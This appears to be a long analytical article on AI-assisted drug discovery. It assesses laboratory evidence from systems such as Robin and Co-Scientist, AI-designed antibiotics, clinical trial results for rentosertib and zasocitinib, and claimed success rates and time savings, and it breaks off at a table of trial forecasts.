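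The researchers grew ARPE-19 cells, a line of human retinal cells, in small wells. They added a compound, waited an hour, then added the particles and waited three more hours. The particles' dye glows only in acid, so a cell lights up after it has swallowed a particle and moved it into its digestive compartment. An instrument then measured each cell's brightness. Control wells received DMSO, a common drug solvent, instead of the compound.

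In the first round, the compound Y-27632 increased uptake. It blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin used this result to propose more candidates, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Uptake was 7.5 times the control level in Finch's analysis, but 1.75 times in a scientist's analysis of the same data. The preprint describes one difference in method, the scientist's subtraction of background light, but calls that background minimal, so the subtraction can't explain the gap. Anyone analysing such data has to choose which readings to count as single living cells, and Finch's results can vary between runs on identical data.

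The comparison between the two drugs is also uneven, because Ghareeb and colleagues used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. They chose the highest concentration they found for each drug in the literature. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure, but they still present ripasudil's stronger result as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses through feedback.

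Ripasudil was also the best of many treatments tested, though it is unclear how many. The preprint mentions five in the first round, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten. The preprint's list of concentrations covers 20 treatments, which fits ten in each round. The best result out of 20 is likely to overstate the true effect, for the same reason that a top score does.

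Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before Robin did. This may well be true, but most of the reasoning behind the proposal had already been published. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and a paper Robin found reported that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in human retinal cells that were poor at it. The general strategy was also known, since Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened for compounds that make these cells take up more debris (*A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, 2020).

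Critics on Twitter called the idea of treating macular degeneration with ripasudil "obvious in retrospect", according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Andrew White, one of the researchers, replied that it would help patients however obvious it was. The team also conceded that the idea was not a "move 37", the famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. White's reply is fair if the drug works, but a cell experiment can't show whether it does. The cells were exposed to ripasudil for four hours, while the disease develops over years. The test also can't show whether eye drops would carry enough of the drug to the retina, at the back of the eye.

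*Nature* published the work in May 2026. In an update to their post, Rodriques and colleagues report validation in primary human retinal cells, which should resemble the cells in a patient's eye more closely than a long-cultured cell line does. They also highlight another of Robin's suggestions, KL001, which increases phagocytosis by acting on the cells' daily rhythm. They know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism, so KL001 is more likely than ripasudil to be a new idea. But nobody has given KL001 to a person, so it has no safety record.

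### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist also uses a language model to rank ideas before people test them, but it keeps revising the ideas as it ranks them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. One agent writes hypotheses and another reviews them against the literature. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated debates between hypotheses and picks the winners. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like those used in chess, which rises with every win and rises more for beating a strong opponent. Another agent rewrites and combines the top-rated hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

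Across 203 research goals, the system's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually had higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses. But the ratings come from the system's own judge. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the tournament as optimisation against an internal judge, with laboratory validation left to others. Gottweis and colleagues partly address this concern by noting that the system does not optimise the rating directly, and they accept that the rating is not an independent measure of truth.

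They also asked the experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had ranked at random, each system would have averaged about 2.5, and a given system would have averaged 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. The experts' preference is therefore weak evidence that the tournament produces better ideas.

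Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for candidates to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its top 30 suggestions and chose five to test on cultured cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin made the cells less viable; the other two drugs did not. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was especially potent. Its IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre) in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. The IC50 was much higher in a control line of blood cells without leukaemia.

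However, doctors had already tested binimetinib against this cancer in a Phase 2 trial. On its own, it had limited effect in heavily pretreated patients whose cancers had RAS mutations. Co-Scientist suggested using it in newly diagnosed patients. In a later analysis in the same paper, the system recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, because the body breaks it down by a route that avoids interactions with common antifungal drugs. Those patients are similar to the ones in the Phase 2 trial. Cell experiments can't show which recommendation, if either, is right.

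In a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, was active in several cell lines:

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
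| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that some dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukaemia cells were less sensitive than the control cells, and halving their growth took about 5 and 10 times as much KIRA6. The researchers suggest that the drug may work best on more primitive kinds of leukaemia cell, which KG-1a represents. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests largely on one cell line. KIRA6 is also a research compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

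The team also tested seven drug combinations in two of the cell lines for synergy, an effect larger than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Five combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two were synergistic in both.

Four of the eight single drugs were active. It is hard to tell from this result how much Co-Scientist contributed, because the paper reports no comparison with drugs that oncologists chose without AI or with drugs chosen at random, and oncologists had filtered the list before the experiments began.

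### The liver-fibrosis experiment

A separate study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, did include a comparison with targets chosen by a scientist. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, chemical changes that affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to the disease. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of protein as targets: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. One of the scientists reviewed the literature and picked two other targets.

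The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They added a signalling protein called TGFβ to cause scarring. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 blocked the scarring at doses that did not harm the cells. The DNMT1 drug did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither of the drugs against the scientist's targets worked.

Two of the AI's three targets worked, and neither of the human's two did. But if exactly two of the five targets were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among the AI's three by chance 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one scientist. It shows that Co-Scientist can make useful suggestions, but not that it chooses targets better than experts do.

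One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. Guan and colleagues report in their abstract that it reduced TGFβ-induced changes by 91%. This figure refers to changes in the structure of chromatin, the packaging of DNA in the cell, not the amount of scar tissue. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring. Many patients already have scars at diagnosis and would need a drug that reverses the damage or stops it from getting worse.

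### How much was already in the literature

Google's best-known demonstration that its Co-Scientist system can generate new hypotheses involved bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had found that certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, get into many bacterial species by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Before publishing this, the group gave Co-Scientist a little background information and asked how the DNA gets into so many species. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation.

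The model could not have read the unpublished result, but *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given it one of their earlier papers, from 2023, which described these pieces of DNA taking viral tails. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, told the magazine that the components of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. This was still useful, and the group had taken years to reach the same answer. But the researchers chose a question that they knew had a good answer, and one such success doesn't show how often the system would be right about an open question.

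The magazine also quoted Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who objected that the liver drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. If he is right, the organoid experiment confirmed an existing idea in a better model of the human liver. Guan and colleagues blame poor models for much of the field's lack of progress, so such a confirmation still has some value.

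The published *Nature* version of Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) contains fewer claims of novelty than the accepted manuscript. For example, the word "novel" was removed from a heading that had included the phrase "potentially novel and impactful results". This may only reflect the journal's style, and the hypotheses are still described as "demonstrably novel" in the abstract. But the AI system has a limited ability to check whether a hypothesis is new. It relies on open-access papers, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that it can miss earlier work behind paywalls. It also has little access to failed experiments, which often go unpublished, so it may propose something that another laboratory has already tried without success.

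A literature search can't find unpublished work, and this limitation became a public issue in September 2026. On 23 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both statements could be true. Claude may have made a real contribution to work that began with the Copenhagen group's findings. Dividing the credit would require knowing what information the model received, when it received it and what it added. An outside reviewer could have checked this before the announcement by examining the records and asking other laboratories that work on similar enzymes. Instead, the group's objection became public only after the company had made its claim. The dispute over who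 discovered the enzyme system doesn't affect whether the enzymes work, which other laboratories can test.

### Kosmos and the step from data to interpretation

An AI system can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct experimental data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in reports by Kosmos, another AI scientist. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and writing up its findings. It does not run new laboratory experiments. Every statement in its reports links to the code or paper it is based on, so a reader can check it.

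Independent scientists evaluated 102 statements from the reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy varied with the type of statement:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Number of statements implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

A synthesis statement combines several findings into an interpretation, such as a claim that a gene protects cells by a particular route. Because there were only 19 such statements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the best estimate is far below those for the other two types of statement.

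Part of the drop may come from errors adding up. If an interpretation depends on two results from data analysis and one from the literature, and their errors are independent, all three will be correct only about 60% of the time. Kosmos makes further mistakes when it combines results, and its developers say it often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Synthesis is also harder to check. A reviewer can rerun code or open a cited paper, but can't confirm an interpretation that goes beyond its sources by checking any one of them.

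Anyone who uses such a report to choose a drug target relies on the interpretation. An overall accuracy of 79% makes the conclusions look more reliable than they are.

### Antibiotics designed by generative models

Laboratory tests of antibiotics are closer to the outcome that matters, because bacteria cause the infection and a drug that kills them in a dish does at least part of what a patient needs. The connection between a brighter retinal cell and eyesight is uncertain. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) tested molecules that AI had designed from scratch. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generated more than 36 million candidate compounds and used models to predict which would kill bacteria without harming human cells.

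They designed the molecules in two ways. In the first, aimed at the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, they started with a small chemical fragment that seemed to have antibacterial activity and used algorithms to build larger molecules around it. This gave about 7 million candidates, which the models narrowed to about 1,000. The team selected 80 and asked chemical suppliers whether they could make them. Only two could be made, and one of those, NG1, killed the bacteria.

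The algorithms designed more than 29 million molecules without a starting fragment to target *Staphylococcus aureus*, including the drug-resistant strains known as MRSA. The team filtered these and had 22 made and tested. Six showed strong activity, and DN1 was the best of them.

In total, chemists made 24 molecules, and seven (29%) worked. This is a high share for new structures, but it applies only to molecules that had passed every filter and that chemists could make. For gonorrhoea, synthesis limited the work much more than activity did. Of the 80 selected designs, 78 were never tested, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

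The researchers then treated infected mice. NG1 reduced bacteria in mice with vaginal gonorrhoea infections, and DN1 did the same in mice with MRSA skin infections. This is stronger evidence than a result in a dish because the drug has to act in living tissue. Experiments on how the molecules work suggested that NG1 interferes with LptA, a protein the bacterium needs to build its outer membrane, while DN1 disrupts bacterial membranes more broadly. The team also chose compounds unlike existing antibiotics. Their novelty is easier to judge than it was for Robin or Co-Scientist because anyone can compare their structures with those of known drugs.

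Like other newly designed molecules, NG1 and DN1 have no safety record in people. Short experiments in infected mice also can't show how quickly bacteria will evolve resistance once many patients are taking the drugs.

### What laboratory evidence can and cannot establish

Laboratory tests can reliably show activity if the experiment has a proper control and someone else can repeat it. They can also establish a mechanism, but this takes more than a correlation. In the liver study, three different drugs against BRD4 all blocked scarring. A side effect unique to one drug could not easily explain this, so the result supports the idea that BRD4 itself is involved in scarring.

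The evidence on mechanism in the Robin study is weaker. Finch's analysis showed that Y-27632 tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues suggest the protein as a possible new drug target. The change was extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be a by-product of the treatment with no effect on phagocytosis or the disease. Researchers could test this by disabling ABCA1 and seeing whether the drug still works. Ghareeb and colleagues also made this measurement with Y-27632, not with ripasudil, the drug they recommend.

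Laboratory tests provide much less information about dose. In a dish, the researcher sets the drug's concentration directly, but in a patient it depends on how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolizes and excretes the drug. A drug that works at 100 micromolar in a well may never reach that concentration in the retina, or may reach it only at a dose that is unsafe elsewhere in the body.

These experiments cannot detect rare harms. For example, cerivastatin, one of the three successes in Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, is a cholesterol medicine that its maker withdrew in 2001 because it caused severe and sometimes fatal muscle breakdown in a small share of patients. A test on leukaemia cells would not reveal this danger, which is known only because many people had taken the drug, since the test involves no muscle or patients.

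Cell and animal tests also cannot establish that a drug benefits patients. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis did well in preclinical studies and then failed in trials because they were unsafe or ineffective. Gottweis and colleagues warn that in leukaemia, the tissue around a tumour can help it resist a drug that kills the same cells in a dish. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on Robin and Co-Scientist, notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Binimetinib, which is potent against cultured leukaemia cells, has already been through one such trial, and it did not work in most of the patients who took it.

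## Clinical trials and success rates of AI-designed drugs

Two of the most advanced drugs that could be called AI-designed are rentosertib, for a lung disease, and zasocitinib, for a skin disease. As of early December 2026, neither had regulatory approval. Zasocitinib has much stronger trial results, but AI contributed less to it. Several other AI-derived drugs have failed, and too few have finished Phase 2 to give a reliable success rate.

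### Rentosertib's first test in patients

Researchers used AI both to identify rentosertib's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) says its software ranked TNIK first among one class of proteins, and a second program then generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the molecules had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular point on TNIK and carried a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket in the protein.

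The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 22 sites in China. It was randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug, and patients stayed on their usual medicines. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was safety, and lung function was a secondary measure. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives these figures for side effects:

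| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial measured lung function as forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can force out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, average FVC had risen by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group it had fallen by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6).

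The drug's apparent effect is the difference between these two changes, about 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range for that difference, from slightly below zero to about 245 millilitres. The result is therefore consistent with a large benefit but does not quite rule out no benefit. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and the best of several results is likely to overstate the true effect.

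Insilico describes the results as a dose-dependent trend, which would make chance a less likely explanation. But two of the groups took 60 mg a day, and the one that took it in a single dose did better. If the dose explains the pattern, the higher peak concentration after a single large dose must matter more than the daily total.

Serious adverse events were most common in the same group, affecting 7 of 18 patients, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence of serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule it out. Abnormal liver function was among the most common side effects, and liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. Tong reports in *AI drug startup touts promising advance in treating lung disease* that several patients developed liver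 injury and a few got worse while taking the drug. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told her the side effects were manageable and the drug "reasonably safe" for such a deadly disease. Patients with a median survival of a few years may well accept more risk than others would, but they need a reliable estimate of the benefit to make that choice.

Later summaries have made the results look stronger. A conference report, *ERS Congress 2025*, states that "the treatment group" gained 188 millilitres. The average gain at the best dose was 98.4 millilitres, so the 188 figure can only describe part of a group. It appears to come from the patients on 60 mg who were taking no other drug against scarring, at most 18 people.

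In its September announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) also uses the trial's data to advertise a "consistent reduction in biological age" across six ageing clocks, which are models that estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood. According to Inc. Russia, the analysis covered 42 of the patients. All six clocks moved in the same direction, but only 21 of 54 comparisons with placebo were statistically significant. The clearest signal came from patients taking 30 mg twice a day, not from the group with the largest lung improvement. The researchers warn that the result does not prove that the drug slows ageing, since treating the lung disease could change the same proteins.

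### What the Phase 3 trial can settle

The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received rentosertib or placebo in September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity, and the key secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease first progresses.

The larger trial should show whether the effect on lung volume is real. If it divides its patients equally between two groups, and they vary as much as the Phase 2a patients did, the margin of error on the difference will shrink from about 125 millilitres to about 40, which would make a true effect of 119 millilitres easy to detect. The margin may be wider because patients will probably vary more over a year than over 12 weeks, but measuring each patient repeatedly will help to narrow it.

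The longer treatment matters at least as much as the larger number of patients. A drug might raise lung volume for a few weeks without slowing the scarring, but such an effect would not easily explain a difference that keeps growing for a year. Regulators also have experience with this measurement. Nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease, reduced the decline in FVC over 52 weeks in its Phase 3 trials (Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues, 2016, *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib*).

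Even if the trial succeeds, several questions will remain unanswered. FVC is still a surrogate endpoint, and one year is too short to measure survival well in a disease that patients typically survive for three to four years. If 160 people take the drug and none suffers liver failure, the risk could still be nearly 2%, by the rule of three. The Phase 2a researchers asked for larger trials with patients "from around the globe", but this one will take place entirely in China. Insilico has planned a separate 60-patient Phase 2a trial in the United States.

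The trial compares rentosertib with a placebo, so it will not show whether AI produces better drugs than chemists. But it will test the AI's choice of target in a way that the laboratory work could not. If the drug blocks TNIK at a tolerable dose and patients still decline at the usual rate, TNIK was probably the wrong protein to target. Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well.

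### Zasocitinib and the disputed "AI" label

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals inside cells. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it and sold it to the Japanese drug company Takeda for $4 billion.

Nimbus worked with Schrödinger, a software company known for physics-based design. This method simulates the atoms of a protein, a candidate molecule and the surrounding water to calculate how tightly the molecule binds. Chemists can then predict how swapping one chemical group for another would change the binding. The calculation uses equations for the forces between atoms, so it does not need to be trained on a large set of similar drugs. A machine-learning model does need that training, but it can then score far more molecules in the same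 time. Developers often use both, running the slower simulations to check the molecules that the faster model ranks highest.

Whether this makes zasocitinib an AI drug depends on the definition. BioSpace describes it as "designed with AI", while Tong puts it among drugs that AI selected or optimised, as distinct from drugs that AI conceived. In a Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026, Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, said that human genetics had pointed to TYK2 and that machine learning had helped to optimise and "polish" the molecule. If physical simulation counts as AI, AI can be credited with much of the design. On a narrower definition, machine learning improved a molecule aimed at a target that people had already found.

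The trial results are strong on any definition. Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials in 21 countries, comparing zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. Doctors scored the skin with the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI). PASI 90 means an improvement of at least 90%, and PASI 100 means completely clear skin. Takeda (2026) reported these results after 16 weeks, each given as zasocitinib / placebo / apremilast:

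| Share of patients with | Trial with 693 patients | Trial with 1,108 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% / 10.7% / 32.1% | 69.2% / 12.6% / 29.7% |
| PASI 90 | 61.3% / 5.0% / 16.8% | 51.9% / 4.0% / 15.9% |
| PASI 100 | 33.4% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 25.2% / 1.1% / 4.3% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and the two trials' results agree. Skin clearance is also a more direct measure of what patients care about than lung volume, because clear skin is itself a benefit.

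In September 2026 Takeda published a comparison of zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an earlier TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. According to Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026), 36.5% of 301 patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of 303 on deucravacitinib.

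This comparison comes closest to showing what better design can add, because both drugs act on the same protein. But it cannot separate the software's contribution from the chemists' or from the effect of the chosen dose. Zasocitinib also has rivals with similar results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* lists Icotyde, a pill from Johnson & Johnson and Protagonist Therapeutics that acts on a different target. Up to 32% of patients taking Icotyde had completely clear skin at 16 weeks. Fierce Biotech cautions that comparisons between separate trials can be unreliable.

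Over 16 weeks, 62.1% of patients taking zasocitinib had at least one adverse event, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. The most common were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, fewer than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Takeda calls the drug "generally well-tolerated" and reports no new safety signals, but its announcement of the Phase 3 data does not break down the serious events by type. The difference from placebo, more than two percentage points, is large enough for reviewers to want that breakdown.

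Takeda also says that zasocitinib is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for the related JAK enzymes. Selectivity matters because several drugs that block JAK enzymes carry warnings about serious infections, blood clots and cancer. The figure comes from laboratory tests, and only long-term use can show whether patients avoid those harms. A further study of about 2,100 participants, intended mainly to monitor safety, is following some of them for up to 156 weeks, but it is open-label.

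Takeda says the FDA has accepted the application under priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. FDA approval would be good evidence that computational methods can help refine a molecule against a known target. It would provide little evidence about whether AI can find the target, a harder claim that is being tested with rentosertib.

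### An early signal that faded, and a drug that did not work

REC-994, a drug from the American company Recursion, had a better start than many drugs that fail. Recursion hoped it would treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can leak and cause seizures or strokes. Researchers disabled a gene linked to the disease in human cells, photographed the cells, and used image-analysis software to look for compounds that made them look healthy again. AI helped select REC-994 but did not design it, because the compound was already known.

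Recursion tested two doses of its drug against a placebo in 62 patients for a year. In 2024 the company announced that the drug had met its safety goal and that brain scans suggested smaller lesions at the higher dose. In May 2025 it dropped the programme, because results from longer treatment had not confirmed the improvement on the scans or in patients' functioning.

Rentosertib's Phase 2a result resembles REC-994's early signal. Both trials were small and mainly tested safety, and in both the encouraging result came from the highest single dose. REC-994's signal came after a year of treatment, four times as long as rentosertib's, and still did not last. Rentosertib may still succeed, but the comparison is a good reason to wait for the 52-week results.

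BenevolentAI, the company that had picked out baricitinib for COVID-19, used its AI system to choose a family of proteins called Trk receptors as targets for eczema. The company hoped that one ointment, BEN-2293, could reduce both the itch and the inflammation. In April 2023 it announced that the ointment was safe in its Phase 2a trial but had not worked better than a placebo on either symptom.

In both cases, the drug was tolerable but showed no benefit. A molecule's safety in short trials depends partly on properties that models can learn from thousands of tested compounds. Far fewer trials exist from which models can learn whether a target drives a disease in people.

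### A study with one volunteer

Insilico's chief executive, Zhavoronkov, was the only participant in the first human study of another of the company's drugs, ISM9528. The drug is a non-opioid painkiller that the company nominated as a candidate in July 2026. Zhavoronkov took single doses of 25, 45 and 90 mg on days 1, 4 and 7 at a clinic in Abu Dhabi, according to the company's December announcement (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Local regulators and an ethics committee authorised the study. Staff measured the drug in his blood, recorded his brain activity and tested his response to cold, electrical stimulation of the ankle and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn.

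One person can provide some useful information. The amount of drug in his blood rose in proportion to the dose, and half of it disappeared about every nine hours. Less than 1% of a dose therefore remains after three days, so earlier doses barely affected the measurements for each new one. The results can help the company plan the doses for a proper Phase 1 trial, and an extreme reaction at these doses would have been a clear warning.

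Results from one person cannot establish that a drug is safe. If one person takes a drug without harm, a 95% confidence range for the risk still reaches up to 95%. People also break drugs down at different rates, and testing one person cannot measure that variation.

The study also cannot show that the drug relieves pain. Zhavoronkov knew what he was taking, there was no placebo, and people often report less pain when they expect relief or have taken the same test before. He also runs the company that owns the drug. The announcement lists the pain tests without giving their results, yet it describes the path from nomination to this study as ending in "clinical validation", which in the usual sense of the term has not started.

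### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

The most quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who found that 80–90% of drugs from AI-focused companies passed Phase 1, well above the industry average. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40%, which they considered comparable to the industry's. They warned that the sample was small.

The Phase 1 figure is based on 24 drugs, of which 21 succeeded. If each drug had a 70% chance of success, the FDA's typical figure for Phase 1, at least 21 of 24 would succeed about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of an advantage, but the analysis pooled newly designed molecules with repurposed drugs, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage is due to AI.

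In Phase 2, 4 of 10 AI-derived drugs succeeded. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so they could fail more often than other drugs or succeed twice as often.

According to a newer PYMNTS report, AI-focused companies also do better in Phase 2, with 45% of their drugs advancing compared with 29% across the industry. The report adds that the clinical data are limited. The gap means more if it is based on many drugs. If the true rate were 29%, at least 9 of 20 drugs would advance by chance about 9% of the time, but at least 45 of 100 would very rarely do so.

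The 45% is also close to the 40% that Jayatunga and colleagues did not regard as an advantage. The two conclusions differ largely because each rate was compared with a different industry average. Such averages depend on the years and diseases they cover. Cancer drugs, for instance, fail more often than most, so a group of companies with few cancer drugs would look better than average even without AI.

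A drug can also advance to Phase 3 without clearly succeeding in Phase 2, because the company decides whether to continue. A small company with one leading product and investors to satisfy has a strong reason to continue after a mixed result, while a large company with dozens of alternatives might drop the same drug. Analysts also have to decide how to count drugs that companies abandoned for lack of money. In a sample of only ten or twenty drugs, a few such decisions can change the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

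Counts of drugs in trials are less useful for judging success than for estimating when better data might arrive. In March 2026 researchers identified 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, up from around 117 eight months earlier, CNA reports. Most are still at an early stage. If 100 of them eventually complete Phase 2 and 40% succeed, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a large advantage over 29% but not a small one. Waqas Haque, a doctor at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, expects many more AI-derived drugs to enter trials in the next three years but does not know whether they will succeed more often.

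Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, said in 2026 that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate than others because too few had completed late-stage trials, though he is among those with the most to gain from a higher rate. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) quotes him alongside a critique from the August issue of *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. According to the critique, clinically meaningful improvements from AI are still lacking, and much of the field has become good at modelling data without proving that the models lead to better decisions about which drugs will be safe and effective.

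The critique fairly describes the published evidence, but a lack of evidence does not show that AI makes no difference. A drug that entered Phase 1 in 2024 would not normally have finished Phase 3 by 2026, however well AI had designed it. The objection is stronger against the models themselves, because companies could record a model's predictions before each trial and publish how often those predictions were right without waiting for a drug to be approved.

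Ren says that when a drug company buys an existing candidate, it looks at the drug's efficacy, safety and behaviour in the body, and does not care whether AI or people made it. Investors are less cautious. PYMNTS puts investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery at $46 billion for the first half of 2026.

### How much time AI saves

There is more data on speed than on success, but nearly all of it comes from the companies themselves. Insilico says its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per programme before it nominates a candidate. Zhavoronkov told Tong that rentosertib took 18 months to reach that point, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. Insilico gives a shorter industry norm elsewhere, so the implied saving of three years is a generous estimate.

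Larger drug companies make similar claims, which CNA collected in November 2026. At Novartis, the average time from the start of a project to a candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three cycles of designing, making and testing molecules, down from eight, and that each cycle takes four weeks, down from eight weeks. Together these changes would cut 64 weeks to 12. A computational scientist at Sanofi expects a smaller gain, with AI shortening early discovery by 20 to 25% within two years.

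None of these companies has published a comparison of similar projects run with and without AI. Laboratory automation and outsourcing have improved over the same years, and a company may use AI first on the projects that look easiest, so AI may not account for all of the reported savings. Still, several competitors report savings of a similar size, and better predictions could plausibly reduce the number of molecules chemists need to make. There is better evidence that AI speeds up early discovery than that it produces more successful drugs, though outsiders cannot yet verify the size of the speedup.

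Faster nomination of drug candidates has not yet led to many late-stage trials. Insilico nominated 35 preclinical candidates between 2021 and late 2026, and rentosertib is the only one it has taken into Phase 3. Zhavoronkov says of the clinical stage that "the speed of traffic is the same for everybody". Haque also doubts that AI-derived drugs will be approved any sooner, because the timeline depends on human trials and regulators.

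Sanofi says that AI also saved time at the clinical stage, beyond any gains from making molecules faster. It used AI to translate early biological results into clinical decisions for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which let it skip a dose-selection study and save at least a year. But such studies also show which side effects become more common as the dose rises, and patients in later trials may be harmed if the model's choice of dose is wrong. For example, the comparison of doses in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial showed that the dose with the best lung results also had the most serious adverse events.

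### Trials on simulated patients

Some companies want to use AI to predict the result of a trial before it starts. This could save a lot of money, because the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials and regulators approve only around 12% of the drugs that enter them. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to simulate people who would qualify for a given trial, then applies a model of the drug to them. QuantHealth, in Tel Aviv, builds its simulated patients from real patients' medical data. Some of these simulations take a month or less.

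In July 2026, BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials whose results were not yet known. By October, six of the results were known, and five of those six forecasts were correct. In December, Biogen (2026) announced the results of two more of the trials.

| Drug or vaccine | Forecast | Result |
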